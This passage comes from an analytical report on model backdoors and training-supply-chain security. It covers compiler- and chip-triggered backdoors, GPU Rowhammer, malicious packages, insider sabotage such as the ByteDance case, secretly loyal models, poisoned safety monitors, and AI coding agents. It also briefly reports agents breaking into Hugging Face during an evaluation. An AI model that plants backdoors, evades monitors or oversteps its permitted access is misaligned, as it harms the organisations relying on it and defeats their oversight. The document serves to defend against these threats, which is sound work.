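ImpNet acts on a finished model, but training code goes through compilers too. A corrupt compiler could insert the altered loss calculation described above. Reviewers would then find nothing wrong in the source code, even though the weights contained the backdoor.

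Other software can change a model's output without changing its weights. In *DiffusionHijack* (2026), a compromised random number generator changes the output of an image generator whose weights are identical to those in the official release.

### Honest compilers and rounding errors

Later attacks work even when nobody has tampered with the compiler. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total slightly. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding 10,000 copies of 0.0001, which should total 1. The result is 0.99999994 on Nvidia's A100 chip and 0.99999905 on the H100. Compilers also reorder calculations to make them faster, with similar effects.

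*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker can use this difference to activate a backdoor. The attacker finds a trigger for which some value early in the network is slightly higher after compilation, then sets a threshold between the two results. The unit therefore outputs zero before compilation and a nonzero value afterwards, and the attacker trains the later layers to give the wrong answer when they receive the nonzero value.

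Across 36 combinations of image model, compiler and processor, the trigger did no better than chance before compilation and worked on 96.6% to 100% of pictures afterwards. Four detectors found nothing unusual in the uncompiled models. *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in seven language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The average success rate ranged from 61.7% to 95.4%, depending on how the user sped up the model. The best of three simple defences cut the rate to 2% or less.

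Möller and colleagues altered image models so that their answer to a chosen picture depends on the type of chip they run on. The models gave different answers on two kinds of Nvidia chip in at least 94% of trials, except where both chips computed exactly the same result. The method works on only a few pictures that the attacker has picked in advance, and it mostly failed with five.

All three attacks require the attacker to supply the weights, so they make downloaded base models riskier but pose little risk to an organisation that trains from scratch with uncompromised code. Because tests on a developer's machine can miss these attacks, the organisation should repeat them on the compiled model, on the type of chip that will run it in service.

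### What attackers have done to real packages

The best-known attack on a machine-learning library took place in the last week of December 2022, when someone uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to PyPI, the public index of Python software. PyTorch's nightly build, a daily test version, depended on a component of the same name from PyTorch's own server, but the installer gave priority to the public copy. According to PyTorch's maintainers, the package collected system details, login keys and other files from users' home directories and sent them to the attacker. The stable version of PyTorch was unaffected.

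Later attackers also went after data or computing time:

- In December 2024, four releases of Ultralytics, a popular package for image recognition, contained a program that mined cryptocurrency on users' machines.
- In May 2025, the security firm ReversingLabs reported fake packages that posed as tools for Alibaba's AI services. They hid a program for stealing information inside a PyTorch model file, because some model formats can run code when a user loads them.
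- In March 2026, two releases of LiteLLM, a package for calling models from many providers, collected passwords and cloud access keys.

None of the public accounts of these four cases describes an altered model. But each malicious program ran with the user's own permissions, so on a training machine it could have overwritten the weights or edited the training code. Stolen cloud keys could let an attacker do the same later. Theft and mining tend to be noticed because they create network traffic or keep the processor busy. An attacker who changed a few lines of a loss calculation would leave fewer signs, so the absence of known cases is weak evidence that none has occurred.

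### Pinned versions and reviewed source

A team can protect itself by pinning its packages, which means listing the exact version of each one with a cryptographic hash of its file. The installer then rejects any file that does not match. Pinning would have blocked the fake torchtriton package, because its hash would not have matched, and would have protected anyone who had pinned an earlier release of Ultralytics or LiteLLM.

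Pinning a package does not help if the pinned version was already malicious. It also delays security fixes, but a team that updates quickly to get them may be among the first to install a bad release. Waiting a week or two before adopting ordinary updates gives others time to notice a problem, but only if it causes visible symptoms.

Building packages from reviewed source code gives more protection. In the Ultralytics and LiteLLM attacks, the malicious code was in the packages uploaded to PyPI but not in the projects' public source code, so a team that built the packages from source would have avoided it. If two teams independently build the same source and get identical files, they know that neither build machine added anything, unless both used the same corrupt tools.

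Reviewing code and building it from source still leaves gaps. A reviewer might approve a malicious loss calculation that looks like an ordinary new feature. Some of Nvidia's libraries are available only in compiled form, so customers can't build them from source. Thompson's compiler attack also survives a rebuild, because the compiler recognises when it is compiling a new copy of itself and inserts the backdoor again.

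The bank could avoid most of this for its loan classifier. Training a network with a million weights takes little more than multiplication, addition and a few simple functions, so a programmer could write the code in a few hundred lines without any machine-learning library. The training run priced earlier takes 6 × 10¹³ FLOP, or about 17 hours on one processor core at a slow billion operations a second. The bank would still have to trust an ordinary compiler, but a colleague could review the entire training program in an afternoon. Training a large language model this way would be prohibitively expensive.

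### Bit flips in GPU memory

A computer's main memory stores each bit as a tiny electric charge. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program repeatedly accesses one row of memory cells, which can make charge leak from the neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip. *GPUHammer* (2025) was the first demonstration on an Nvidia GPU, the A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out.

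Flipping a single bit in one of a model's weights can ruin the model. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the highest bit of a weight's exponent multiplies a small weight by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. *GPUHammer* used such flips to reduce a model's accuracy.

The attacks have since become far more powerful. The figures below are all for the A6000 and come from *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026).

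| Attack | Bit flips per gigabyte | What the attackers achieved |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Damaged a model's weights |
| GeForge | 18 | Control of the system, with one standard protection off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Control of the system |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Control of the system, with one standard protection off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Control of the system, even with error correction on |

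(The protection in question is the IOMMU, which limits the parts of main memory that a device can reach.)

Memory chips detect rows that a program opens unusually often and refresh the neighbouring rows. Earlier attackers hid their attack rows among decoys, but opened both equally often. GPUThor opens the attack rows several times more often than the decoys. On another card, the A5000, it caused over 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte.

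Nvidia had recommended error-correcting memory as the main defence. It corrects one flipped bit in each block of 16 bytes and detects two, but three can go undetected. With error correction on, GPUThor caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour on the A6000. Such an error shuts the GPU down until someone resets it, but the GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to stop, during which the attacker's program can use the corrupted data. The team reported the attack to Nvidia in April 2026.

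All of these attacks require running a program on the same GPU, but the program needs no special permissions. It could belong to another customer of a cloud company that shares GPUs between customers, or it could be an ordinary program on the organisation's own machine. All five attacks target cards with GDDR6 memory. The H100 and other chips for training large models use a different kind, called HBM, so these experiments don't show that a frontier training cluster is vulnerable.

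### From damage to a chosen backdoor

The effect of a bit flip depends on when it happens. If it changes a weight while the model is in use, the error lasts until the operator reloads the model from disk. If it happens during training, the program may save the error with the weights. Later training steps will often correct it, just as they would probably disturb a pattern planted in the initial weights. A flip just before the program saves the model is more likely to last.

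Random damage will almost never create a backdoor, because a backdoor requires particular changes to particular weights. Rakin, He and Fan showed in 2020 that flipping 84 well-chosen bits, out of about 88 million in the weights, could give an image classifier a backdoor that worked on 92% of pictures. An attacker would need to know the weights to choose the bits, and then flip those bits without flipping many others.

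Rowhammer is poorly suited to this. Even at GPUThor's rate, only about one bit in 75,000 on the A6000 will flip, and which bits flip depends on the individual card. The attacker would have to get each target weight stored where one of its bits can be flipped. With error correction on, each change would also need at least three flips in the same 16 bytes to go unnoticed. Lin and colleagues tested four memory banks on each of four cards and found only two places where three bits flipped together.

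The last column of the table points to an easier method, which is to flip bits in the page table, the record of which parts of memory each program may use. Once attackers control the system, they can edit the weights or the training code directly and plant any backdoor described so far. The main danger for an organisation that trains models is therefore an intruder who takes over the machine, rather than one who flips individual bits in the weights.

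### Backdoors built into a chip

A dishonest chip maker can use the chip's own circuitry to backdoor a model, without relying on weak memory cells. *Evil from Within* (2023) describes a malicious circuit inside a commercial machine-learning accelerator. The circuit does nothing until someone programs it after the chip is in use. It then gives a traffic-sign classifier a backdoor by replacing a few of the model's parameters as the chip processes them. The stored weights and all of the software remain clean, so inspecting only those won't reveal the attack.

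The attack requires someone to add the circuit during design or manufacture, and someone to program it later with changes that suit the particular model. It changes only a small number of parameters because the accelerator has little memory to spare.

This backdoor affects a model in use, and it disappears if the organisation moves the model to a clean chip. Planting one through a chip during training, which *Evil from Within* does not attempt, would be harder. The weights change at every step, so the circuit couldn't just substitute a few values calculated in advance. It would have to detect the training calculation and interfere with it repeatedly, and its designer wouldn't know what model the customer would be training.

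The organisation could run the same model on chips from two makers and compare the answers. But the answers would differ only on inputs that contain the trigger, so the comparison has to cover live inputs, which roughly doubles the cost of running the model. That cost is trivial for the bank's loan classifier.

### What a cloud host can do

A host that rents out machines normally controls the software that starts them and divides them among customers. It can read and change the memory a customer is using, replace files on the disk, supply false random numbers or swap out the training program. It can therefore do anything a corrupt library could, and it can also see the data and the finished model.

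Confidential computing aims to remove this power. The processor encrypts the customer's memory with a key that the host cannot read. Before sending anything valuable, the customer checks the machine in a procedure called remote attestation:

1. The processor calculates a hash of the software that has started in the protected area.
2. It signs the hash with a secret key built into the chip.
3. The customer checks the signature against the chip maker's records and compares the hash with the expected one.
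4. If both are correct, the customer sends the data and the keys to decrypt it.

Starting with the H100, Nvidia chips extend this protection to the GPU. The customer then has to trust the chip makers but, in principle, not the host.

Attestation proves which program started, but not that the program is free of malicious code. If the bank's training library contains a blind backdoor, the protected machine will run it and the signature will still be valid.

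The protection is also weaker against someone who can open the server. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on recent Intel and AMD processors. They built a device from parts that cost less than $1,000, placed it between the processor and its memory, and recorded the encrypted traffic. These processors always encrypt the same value at the same address in the same way, so the researchers could recognise repeated values and work out secret keys, including those used for attestation.

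A dishonest host with such a key can forge the signature in step 2. The customer then sends the data to an unprotected machine, believing it is protected, and the host can edit the weights there. The researchers also used stolen keys to defeat Nvidia's GPU protection, which relies on the processor's attestation. Intel and AMD consider physical attacks of this kind outside the scope of their products' protections.

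Confidential computing is still worth having because it makes attacks much harder for an intruder who breaks into the host's systems remotely, or for an administrator without access to the building. It offers less protection against a dishonest host or a government that can order the host to cooperate. A customer who fears either has a stronger reason to buy machines.

### Renting or owning

The table compares who could tamper with a training run under each arrangement.

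| Who | Rented machine | Rented, with confidential computing | Owned machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host's administrators, working remotely | Yes | Only through a flaw in the protection | No host |
| Someone who can open the server | Yes | Yes, with an attack like TEE.fail | Yes, but the owner decides who gets in |
| Makers of chips, firmware and drivers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Authors of libraries and compilers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

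Firmware is software built into a machine's components, and some of it runs before the operating system starts. Drivers let the operating system control devices such as GPUs. Both can have extensive access to a computer, and their makers often publish only the compiled version. The machine's owner has to keep them up to date, which a large cloud company may do better than a bank with a small technical team. If the bank maintains its own server badly, that server could be easier to break into than a rented one.

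Owners also face the risk that a reseller or courier could tamper with a server before it arrives, or that a used GPU may come with altered firmware. But an owner can disconnect the training machines from the internet, which would stop a malicious package from sending out stolen keys or receiving instructions. Disconnecting them wouldn't stop a blind backdoor, which needs no connection.

The bank can train its classifier on a laptop it owns, but a cluster like Olmo 3's would cost perhaps $66 million. That is a lot to pay to avoid trusting one party, the host, especially if it has little reason to attack. An organisation that can't afford a cluster should at least rent whole GPUs, so that no other customer can run a Rowhammer program on them. It could also repeat some training steps on a second, unrelated cloud, which might expose a dishonest host but not a flaw in chips that both hosts bought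 from the same maker.

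## People and AI agents inside the organisation

A bank that owns its training machine and keeps it offline doesn't have to trust a cloud host, but its own staff can still log in. Unlike a stranger who posts text on the web, they can reach the weights, the random seed, the training code and the post-training examples. They also know which tests the finished model has to pass.

### What an insider can reach

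The table shows what an insider could plant with each kind of access, and whether a cryptographic guarantee could keep others from finding it.

| What the insider can change | What they could plant | Could it be undetectable? |
|---|---|---|
| The finished weights | An edited or rebuilt network | Yes, to someone who can only query the model. Proofs that cover a reader of the weights need special conditions, such as very wide layers |
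| The code that draws random numbers | Initial weights tailored to a secret key | Yes, even to a reader of the weights, but only if the model has a random layer that training leaves alone |
| The seed alone | A favourable order of the training examples | No known guarantee |
| The rest of the training code | Any of the above, or a second task hidden in the loss | As for the weights, though the code itself may give the attack away |
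| Post-training data | A rule that the model learns from examples | No known guarantee |
| The software that runs the finished model | A signature verifier beside an untouched network | Yes, to customers, but not to a colleague who reads that software |
| The release decision | Nothing new, but a suspect version could go out untested | No |

These guarantees cover only the model. Under the white-box definition, the tester has the weights and the training data, but no login records, code history or second training run. Snoogle's client would also lack these, but an in-house team can have all three. An insider therefore has to hide the act of planting a backdoor as well as the backdoor itself. For example, the seed check described earlier will reveal the cosine backdoor, even though no efficient test of the weights will.

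In other ways an insider is better placed than the author of a corrupt library, who may never see the finished model. The insider can measure how well the backdoor works, try again if it fails, and train the model to pass the detectors the team uses.

An insider can also keep using a signature backdoor after leaving. When an employee resigns, the bank closes their accounts and changes the passwords, but the verification key stays in the model and the employee still has the signing key. The bank would have to replace the model to lock them out, which takes minutes for a loan classifier and could take months for a large language model.

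### The ByteDance case

The best-known case of an insider interfering with training comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In October 2024, it confirmed that it had fired an intern who "maliciously interfered" with the training of its models (Rogelberg, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, 2024). ByteDance called rumours of millions of dollars in losses and more than 8,000 affected GPUs "seriously exaggerated" (NDTV, *TikTok Maker Bytedance Sues Intern For AI Breach, Seeks 9 Crore*).

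ByteDance itself made a narrower claim, alleging that the intern, Tian Keyu, had tampered with code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that, according to ByteDance, the tampering disrupted a research project in its commercialisation technology team but did not affect its official projects or other business. ByteDance sued Tian in Beijing for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology.

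The court of first instance found a breach of contract and awarded ByteDance 500,000 yuan, or about $75,000. It rejected the company's 8-million-yuan claim and its demand for an apology, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). ByteDance's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026. The judgment is unpublished, and accounts of it differ. Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his three years of wages plus some of the company's legal costs, while 凤凰网科技 reports he lost his wages in addition to that sum.

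The two sides also disagree about what happened, and 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026) compares their versions. In a podcast that month, Tian admitted stopping or freezing another intern's programs about five times over roughly ten days, using a program GPT had written for him. He said the other intern had been taking computing time from colleagues, and he denied touching anyone else's experiments.

Within a day, a long statement appeared with the names of five people who had worked with him. It alleges that the interference lasted from March to the end of July 2024 and affected the random seeds, the weights of a model that another project relied on, and the cluster's PyTorch code. According to 虎嗅's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026), the statement says that training for a video project at first broke down every day or two and later could hardly run for three hours. Colleagues in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle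 took turns watching it around the clock. No court is known to have confirmed these allegations.

The statement alleges a hidden way to run commands on the team's machines, allegedly meant to make other people's training fail. That is a backdoor in the older computing sense. Neither side describes a backdoor in a model, but someone with the alleged access could have planted almost anything listed in the table above.

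The statement also suggests how hard a quieter attack would be to catch. If it is accurate, a team spent months looking for the cause of obvious failures, and Tian sat in on the meetings where they discussed what to check next. A backdoor that caused no failures would have given them no reason to look. The statement says that an early fault disappeared when a researcher downloaded the affected weights again from Hugging Face, though nobody worked out what had been wrong with the old copy. Comparing the two files' hashes is quick and might have helped, because it would have shown that somebody had altered one of them.

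### Deletion and theft

Two later court cases involved insiders who destroyed or stole material. In September 2024, an engineer at a Beijing company deleted 89 terabytes of another department's data, including training material and models. 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做內鬼 17小時清空公司AI遊戲89TB數據* (2026) reports that the deletion ran for 17 hours before anyone stopped it. Prosecutors concluded that he wanted storage space for an acquaintance's model. He was sentenced to five years and ten months in prison, and a higher court upheld the sentence. IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) describes the case as Beijing's first criminal case over sabotage of an AI model.

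The company had told his department weeks earlier that it would lose access to that cluster after moving its files. His old account still worked, and it let him delete files with the highest administrator rights. With the same rights he could have replaced a model instead of deleting it, and nobody would have had a reason to notice within 17 hours.

In the other case, Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, copied more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI hardware and software to a personal account over roughly a year. A judge overturned his conviction for economic espionage and, in September 2026, sentenced him to just under a year in prison for stealing trade secrets, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

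As of October 2026, there is no publicly documented case of an insider deliberately planting a backdoor in a model. This may be partly because a thief can sell what they steal immediately, whereas an insider can use a backdoor only if the organisation puts the model into service and they can later send it inputs. As with malicious packages, though, the lack of known cases is weak evidence that none has occurred, because a backdoor need not cause the missing data or failed training runs that alerted people in the two Chinese cases.

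### When the leaders are the threat

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is more concerned with the people who run an organisation than with employees who work against it by planting backdoors. Lamerton summarises the paper's three dangers: AI workforces loyal only to an institution's leaders, secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a small group's exclusive access to AI that could help it seize power.

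*A research agenda for secret loyalties* (2026) defines a secret loyalty as a deliberately created tendency to advance a particular actor's interests, which operators, auditors and users don't know about. The actor, or principal, could be a government, a company or a single executive. Secret loyalties vary in when the model acts on them and how freely it chooses what to do. A model that inserts one particular flaw into code whenever it reads a password has a very narrow loyalty, which is a backdoor. A model with the broadest kind would look for chances to help its principal in every conversation and decide how to do so. It would need no trigger, so the proofs about undetectable backdoors don't apply to it directly. Nobody has yet shown that current methods can produce such a model.

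In July 2025, Grok 4 turned out to consult Elon Musk's stated views before answering some political questions, which hints at how a secretly loyal model might behave. xAI, which Musk owns, said that this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, it was not a secret loyalty, because nobody intended it. It was also easy to spot. *Secretly loyal AIs* uses a stricter definition, which also requires the model to conceal its loyalty.

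Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained four versions of Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, to have narrow secret loyalties. The models learned to encourage users to take extreme and harmful actions in favour of a particular politician, but only in certain circumstances. Auditors with realistic resources who could only query the models could not tell them from ordinary ones. Asking the models directly never worked, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind of loyalty to look for. Monitoring the training data did reveal the loyalties.

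An in-house team has that data, so it has a good chance of catching a lone employee who tries this. It has much less chance of catching its own leaders, who decide who may look at the data, choose the auditor and can dismiss anyone who asks too many questions. Training in-house offers no protection against them. If a regulator suspected that a bank's chief executive wanted a loan classifier that favours friends, it might even prefer an outside trainer whom the executive doesn't control.

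A dishonest leader still needs engineers to do the work, and any of them could refuse or report it. That has always made large conspiracies difficult. If AI agents do most of the engineering, the leader needs fewer people, which is why Davidson and colleagues treat loyal AI workforces as a danger in their own right.

*A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends that developers apply "zero-trust" rules to the training pipeline, so that the system checks every access request, even an executive's. It also advises governments to buy AI from several companies and to get their evaluation tools from someone other than the developer. The joint coin-flipping described earlier could help too, but only if the auditor answers to a regulator or an independent board, because an auditor whom the chief executive hires and pays might agree to any seed.

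### AI agents that write the training code

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. This is Anthropic's own measurement, and it doesn't show how carefully anyone checked the code.

Code review is likely to suffer unless review capacity grows too. If the human engineers still wrote as much as before and AI wrote 80% of the code, there would be five times as much code in total, and the same reviewers could give each line only a fifth of the attention. If the engineers wrote less, the total would grow more slowly, but fewer of them would know the code well enough to notice a wrong loss calculation. An AI model could review the code too, but if the same model also wrote it, one backdoor could make the model write a flaw and then approve it.

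For most organisations, the coding model also belongs to another company. A bank that trains its own classifier with code from such a model must again trust an outside party, one with much the same power as the author of a training library. If the bank can only query the coding model, it cannot rule out that the model contains a signature backdoor. In the experiments with poisoned models that run commands, a company's name in a file path was enough to trigger the backdoor, which shows how a cruder attack might work.

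The bank can read the code that the coding model produces, and checking a few hundred lines of training code is far easier than checking a million weights. Once the bank has approved the code, it no longer matters what is hidden in the model that wrote it. Keeping the code short therefore protects the bank better than choosing the most trustworthy coding model.

That advantage disappears if an agent can also run commands on the training machine. It then has the same access as a member of staff and can change the weights, the seed or the data without anyone reading the code. It may do harm even if nobody has planted anything in it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. The organisation should give an agent a copy of the code to work on and have a person move approved changes to the training machine. It can also record everything the agent does, a level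 of monitoring few employees would accept.

A developer might use another AI model to watch the agent, but an insider could corrupt the monitor first. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites Bowers and colleagues (2026), who planted a backdoor in a safety classifier using only 32 poisoned examples, without weakening the classifier enough for ordinary adversarial testing to detect. A monitor from a different company is safer, because someone would have to corrupt both models.

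A coding model that helps build its successor could in principle pass on a backdoor by altering the training code or the training examples, much as Ken Thompson's compiler passed one on to new versions of itself. This would be harder than Thompson's attack, because the model's changes would have to get past whoever reads them, while his compiler's source code showed no sign of the backdoor.

### Protection against theft and against tampering

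The best-known security standard for AI developers concerns theft. In RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues define five levels according to which attackers a developer could probably stop:

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professionals looking for easy targets.
- SL3: criminal gangs and insiders.
- SL4: routine operations by the most capable states.
- SL5: those states' highest-priority operations.

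A developer that meets SL3 could probably stop an employee from copying the weights, but that doesn't mean it could stop the same employee from changing them.

Giving fewer people access and keeping records of what they do help against both theft and tampering. Limiting how much data can leave the building helps only against theft. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights would fill 671 gigabytes, so an insider who could send out only a gigabyte a day would need nearly two years to steal them. Tampering requires almost no data. The 250 documents that made models write gibberish would take up only a few megabytes, and an altered loss calculation is a few lines of code.

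The organisation can guard against tampering by having two employees approve the data, the code and the finished weights and sign a hash of each. The machine that runs the model can then reject any file that lacks both signatures. The signatures prove only that a file has not changed since both employees signed, so they should sign the data and code before training starts.

A company that fears theft will let as few people as possible see the weights and training code, but this also leaves fewer people who might notice tampering. The developer of a fully open model like Olmo 3 has little to lose from theft, and outsiders can help look for tampering. The developer still has to make sure that the published files are the right ones.

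### A small team or a large provider

A bank with five engineers has fewer people who could betray it than a provider with hundreds, but the provider probably has better controls, such as a security department, detailed records and a rule that a second person must approve every change. To see how much such a rule can matter, suppose that in any year one employee in 10,000 would tamper with a model if they could.

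| | Five people with access | 500 people with access |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can act alone | 0.05% | 4.9% |
| Every change needs two people | 0.00001% | 0.12% |

The first row gives the chance that at least one of them is dishonest, and the second gives the chance that at least two are. With the two-person rule, the provider is nearly as safe as a team of five without it, despite having a hundred times as many people. The rule helps the small team even more. The real risks are higher because a dishonest employee can deceive a busy colleague or use a stolen password, but both can happen in small companies too.

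The chance that an employee is dishonest probably also differs between the provider and the bank. A single change at the provider could affect every customer, so criminals and foreign governments have more reason to target its staff. The bank's own engineers are less useful to these outsiders, but they may have a personal interest in which loans the classifier approves.

A large company can still have weak controls. ByteDance is one of the largest technology companies, and even by Tian's own account, an intern could repeatedly stop a colleague's training runs. A small team may have only one person who understands the training code. It can require two people to approve every change, but the second approval adds little protection if that person can't tell what the change does. Paying an outside specialist to read the code before each run would be better.

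The bank can also have two engineers each train its loan classifier on a separate laptop, from the same approved data, code and seed, and compare the results. This takes minutes and would expose almost any change that one of them had made alone to the weights or the random numbers. A second training run for a model like Olmo 3 would cost about $3.8 million in computer rental, so a team training one has to rely on signatures, records and code review instead.

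## Checking or cleaning a model trained by someone else

The bank would have less reason to train its own classifier if Snoogle could prove that it had trained the model honestly, or if the bank could disable a backdoor without first finding it. Both are possible in some cases. The more cases they cover, the less an organisation gains by training in-house.

### Proofs of correct training

Suppose the bank writes the training program, supplies the records and fixes the random seed, and needs Snoogle only for its computers. If both sides also agree on how to round numbers, only one result is correct, and Snoogle can prove cryptographically that it delivered that result. The bank can check the proof far faster than it could repeat the training.

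Training consists largely of multiplying tables of numbers, and checking such a multiplication can take far less work than repeating it. Suppose Snoogle claims that multiplying *A* by *B* gives *C*, where each table has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. Repeating the work the usual way takes 10¹² multiplications. The bank can instead pick a random list *r* of 10,000 zeros and ones and compare *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes 3 × 10⁸ multiplications. If *C* is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time. With twenty random lists, a wrong table has less than one chance in a million of passing, and the check takes 0.6% of the original work. Modern proof systems also use random checks, but they cover a whole program and put the evidence in a short file.

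Vafa (2026) describes two arrangements in *Backdoors in ML*, an MIT guest lecture. In one, an honest party supplies the random numbers and the provider proves that it trained correctly. In the other, which suits a client with private data, the client and the provider compute the model jointly without the provider seeing the data.

A proof is about the result, so it would expose a dishonest Snoogle, a cloud host that edited the weights, or a chip that miscalculated. Confidential computing, by contrast, requires trust in the chip's maker.

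Goldwasser and colleagues warned in 2022 that producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) say the available methods require too much computation for deep learning. In April 2026, Vafa still saw "a long way to go" before they became practical for large models.

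Proofs that take less computation would not help the bank if it hires Snoogle for its expertise. If Snoogle writes the training program, it can include a blind backdoor and then truthfully prove that it ran the program. The bank would have to read and understand the program to find the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this case much harder and leave it open. A proof also cannot show that the training data was clean, so if Snoogle chose the data, it could poison the model and still produce a valid proof.

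### Repeating some of the steps elsewhere

A client can also send part of the training to several clouds and compare the results. Jia and colleagues designed a version for clients who have almost no computers of their own:

1. The client specifies the data, the program and the starting weights, and divides the training into short stretches.
2. One cloud, the primary server, carries out the whole run and returns the weights after each stretch.
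3. For some randomly chosen stretches, the client has other clouds repeat the work from the same starting weights.
4. The client measures how much each pair of returned models differs.
5. It looks for the most tightly bunched group of differences, which should come from pairs of honest servers, and tests whether the primary server's differences fit in.

If half of 16 servers are honest, 28 of the 120 possible pairs are between honest servers. An honest primary server should therefore differ from seven other servers in much the same way as the servers in those 28 pairs differ from each other.

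Honest servers never return identical models, because each server in the experiments used its own random seed, and chips and compilers round differently. Training in short stretches limits how far the models can drift apart. The client also compares the models' behaviour rather than their weights, because a dishonest server can lower its learning rate until its weights hardly stand out from the others. With the preferred measure, Zest, the client covers up parts of some reference pictures, records how each model's answers change, and summarises which parts matter to each model.

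The main tests used image classifiers. In each of 15 runs, eight honest servers and eight dishonest ones ran the same stretch of training, and every dishonest server planted a different backdoor. The method caught all 120 dishonest servers and wrongly flagged one of the 120 honest ones, an accuracy of 99.6%. Attackers who knew the measure, and even the reference pictures, failed to make their models look honest. These results are good evidence that the method works against the attacks the team tried, but they don't prove that it works against others.

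The comparison method has to suit how the models are trained. When the team raised the learning rate tenfold, the honest models differed so much that the method could no longer identify them. The method did work on a small language model that sorted news articles by topic, in a test with three honest servers and two dishonest ones. But Zest applies only to classifiers, and Jia and colleagues know of no suitable measure for models that write text.

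The cost depends on how many stretches the client checks. If the client checks nine of 45 stretches and the comparison never fails, the client has a 20% chance of catching an attacker who tampers with only one. The chance rises to 69% if the attacker tampers with five stretches and 92% with ten. An attacker who tampers only once, early in training, also risks later training erasing the backdoor.

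Each extra server adds 20% to the computing bill, so two would add 40%, or about $1.5 million for a project like Olmo 3, priced earlier at $3.8 million. But the usual statistical test needs about six honest servers to work well. If two of eight servers might be dishonest, the client has to pay for seven extra servers, which adds 140%, or $5.3 million. With five servers, the team had to use a different test, whose threshold it chose after seeing its results.

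The method also relies on dishonest providers not cooperating. If several return the same backdoored model, the copies will closely resemble each other, and the client may mistake them for the honest group. In one test, three providers each did the same job five times, and the method still identified the one dishonest provider. It could fail if there were as many dishonest copies as honest ones. A second dishonest provider could also tell the primary server which stretches the client was checking. The client can prevent this by waiting until the primary server has returned a stretch before sending it to anyone else.

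Even unconnected providers may use the same corrupt library or flawed type of chip, and their results would then agree. Their results would also agree if the client's data were poisoned or its base model already had a backdoor. In some of the tests, the starting model was backdoored, and the method correctly didn't flag the honest servers that continued training it. The method can therefore clear a server for its own stretch of training, but it can't show that the finished model is clean.

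*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) needs only one provider, but the client must trust a protected processor. This processor recomputes randomly chosen steps of the work that an ordinary GPU does beside it, and stops the run if the results differ by more than a set tolerance. In *OVIG* (2026), a provider that does post-training must commit to its final weights and to enough evidence for an audit committee to replay the work. OVIG allows for rounding differences between machines but does not cover attacks on the optimiser's stored state, the running averages that many training methods use to decide the next step.

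Any tolerance lets an attacker deviate slightly. A deviation of 0.01% per step looks like rounding, but a hundred such deviations in the same direction add up to 1%, which was enough to plant the collision backdoor described earlier. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* therefore keeps a running total of the small differences and issues its certificate only if that total stays within a limit.

### Correcting an answer with answers to other questions

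A client who cannot check the training may still be able to make the model safe, which Or Zamir compares to washing germs off one's hands without needing to see them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is possible for some kinds of model, even if they contain an undetectable backdoor.

Vafa introduces the idea with a calculator that gives wrong answers to a few sums. To add 595 and 1,431 safely, the user picks a random number, such as 212, and has the calculator add it to the first number and subtract it from the second. The user then adds the results, 807 and 1,219, to get 2,026, repeats this with other random numbers, and takes the most common answer. Someone who had tampered with the sum 595 + 1,431 would gain nothing, because the user never enters it.

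The same trick works on a model if the true answers follow a simple rule. Suppose the bank wants a risk score instead of a yes or no, and the true score is linear, meaning that each extra unit of an input always adds or subtracts the same number of points. An applicant who should score 70 has paid Snoogle to clean his profile, and the model gives him a 5. The bank can recover the right score without knowing this:

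1. Draw a line in a random direction from the applicant's details, and pick two random points on it. Each point is a made-up application.
2. Ask the model to score both. Say that the first is 6 units from the applicant and scores 58, and the second is 8 units away and scores 54.
3. The score falls by 2 points per unit, so at the applicant's own position it should be 58 + 12 = 70.
4. Repeat with other lines and take the median.

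The bank has to choose the points so that each one, taken alone, is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range of possible applications. Snoogle then can't aim its wrong answers at them. If the model is wrong on 5% of all possible applications, each line has at most a 10% chance of containing a wrong answer. With 21 lines, the median can be badly wrong only if at least 11 lines contain a wrong answer, which happens less than once in 500,000 attempts.

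Small errors are a bigger problem. With 100 inputs, a typical random point in a ball centred on the applicant lies 99% of the way to the surface, because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is near its surface. The bank therefore has to extend a line a long way from two points that are close together, which magnifies any error in their scores. The basic theorem allows for errors to be magnified by 20 times the number of inputs. To correct a score to within one point, a bank needs a model that is accurate on most applications to within 0.01 points if there are five inputs, and 0.0005 points if there are 100.

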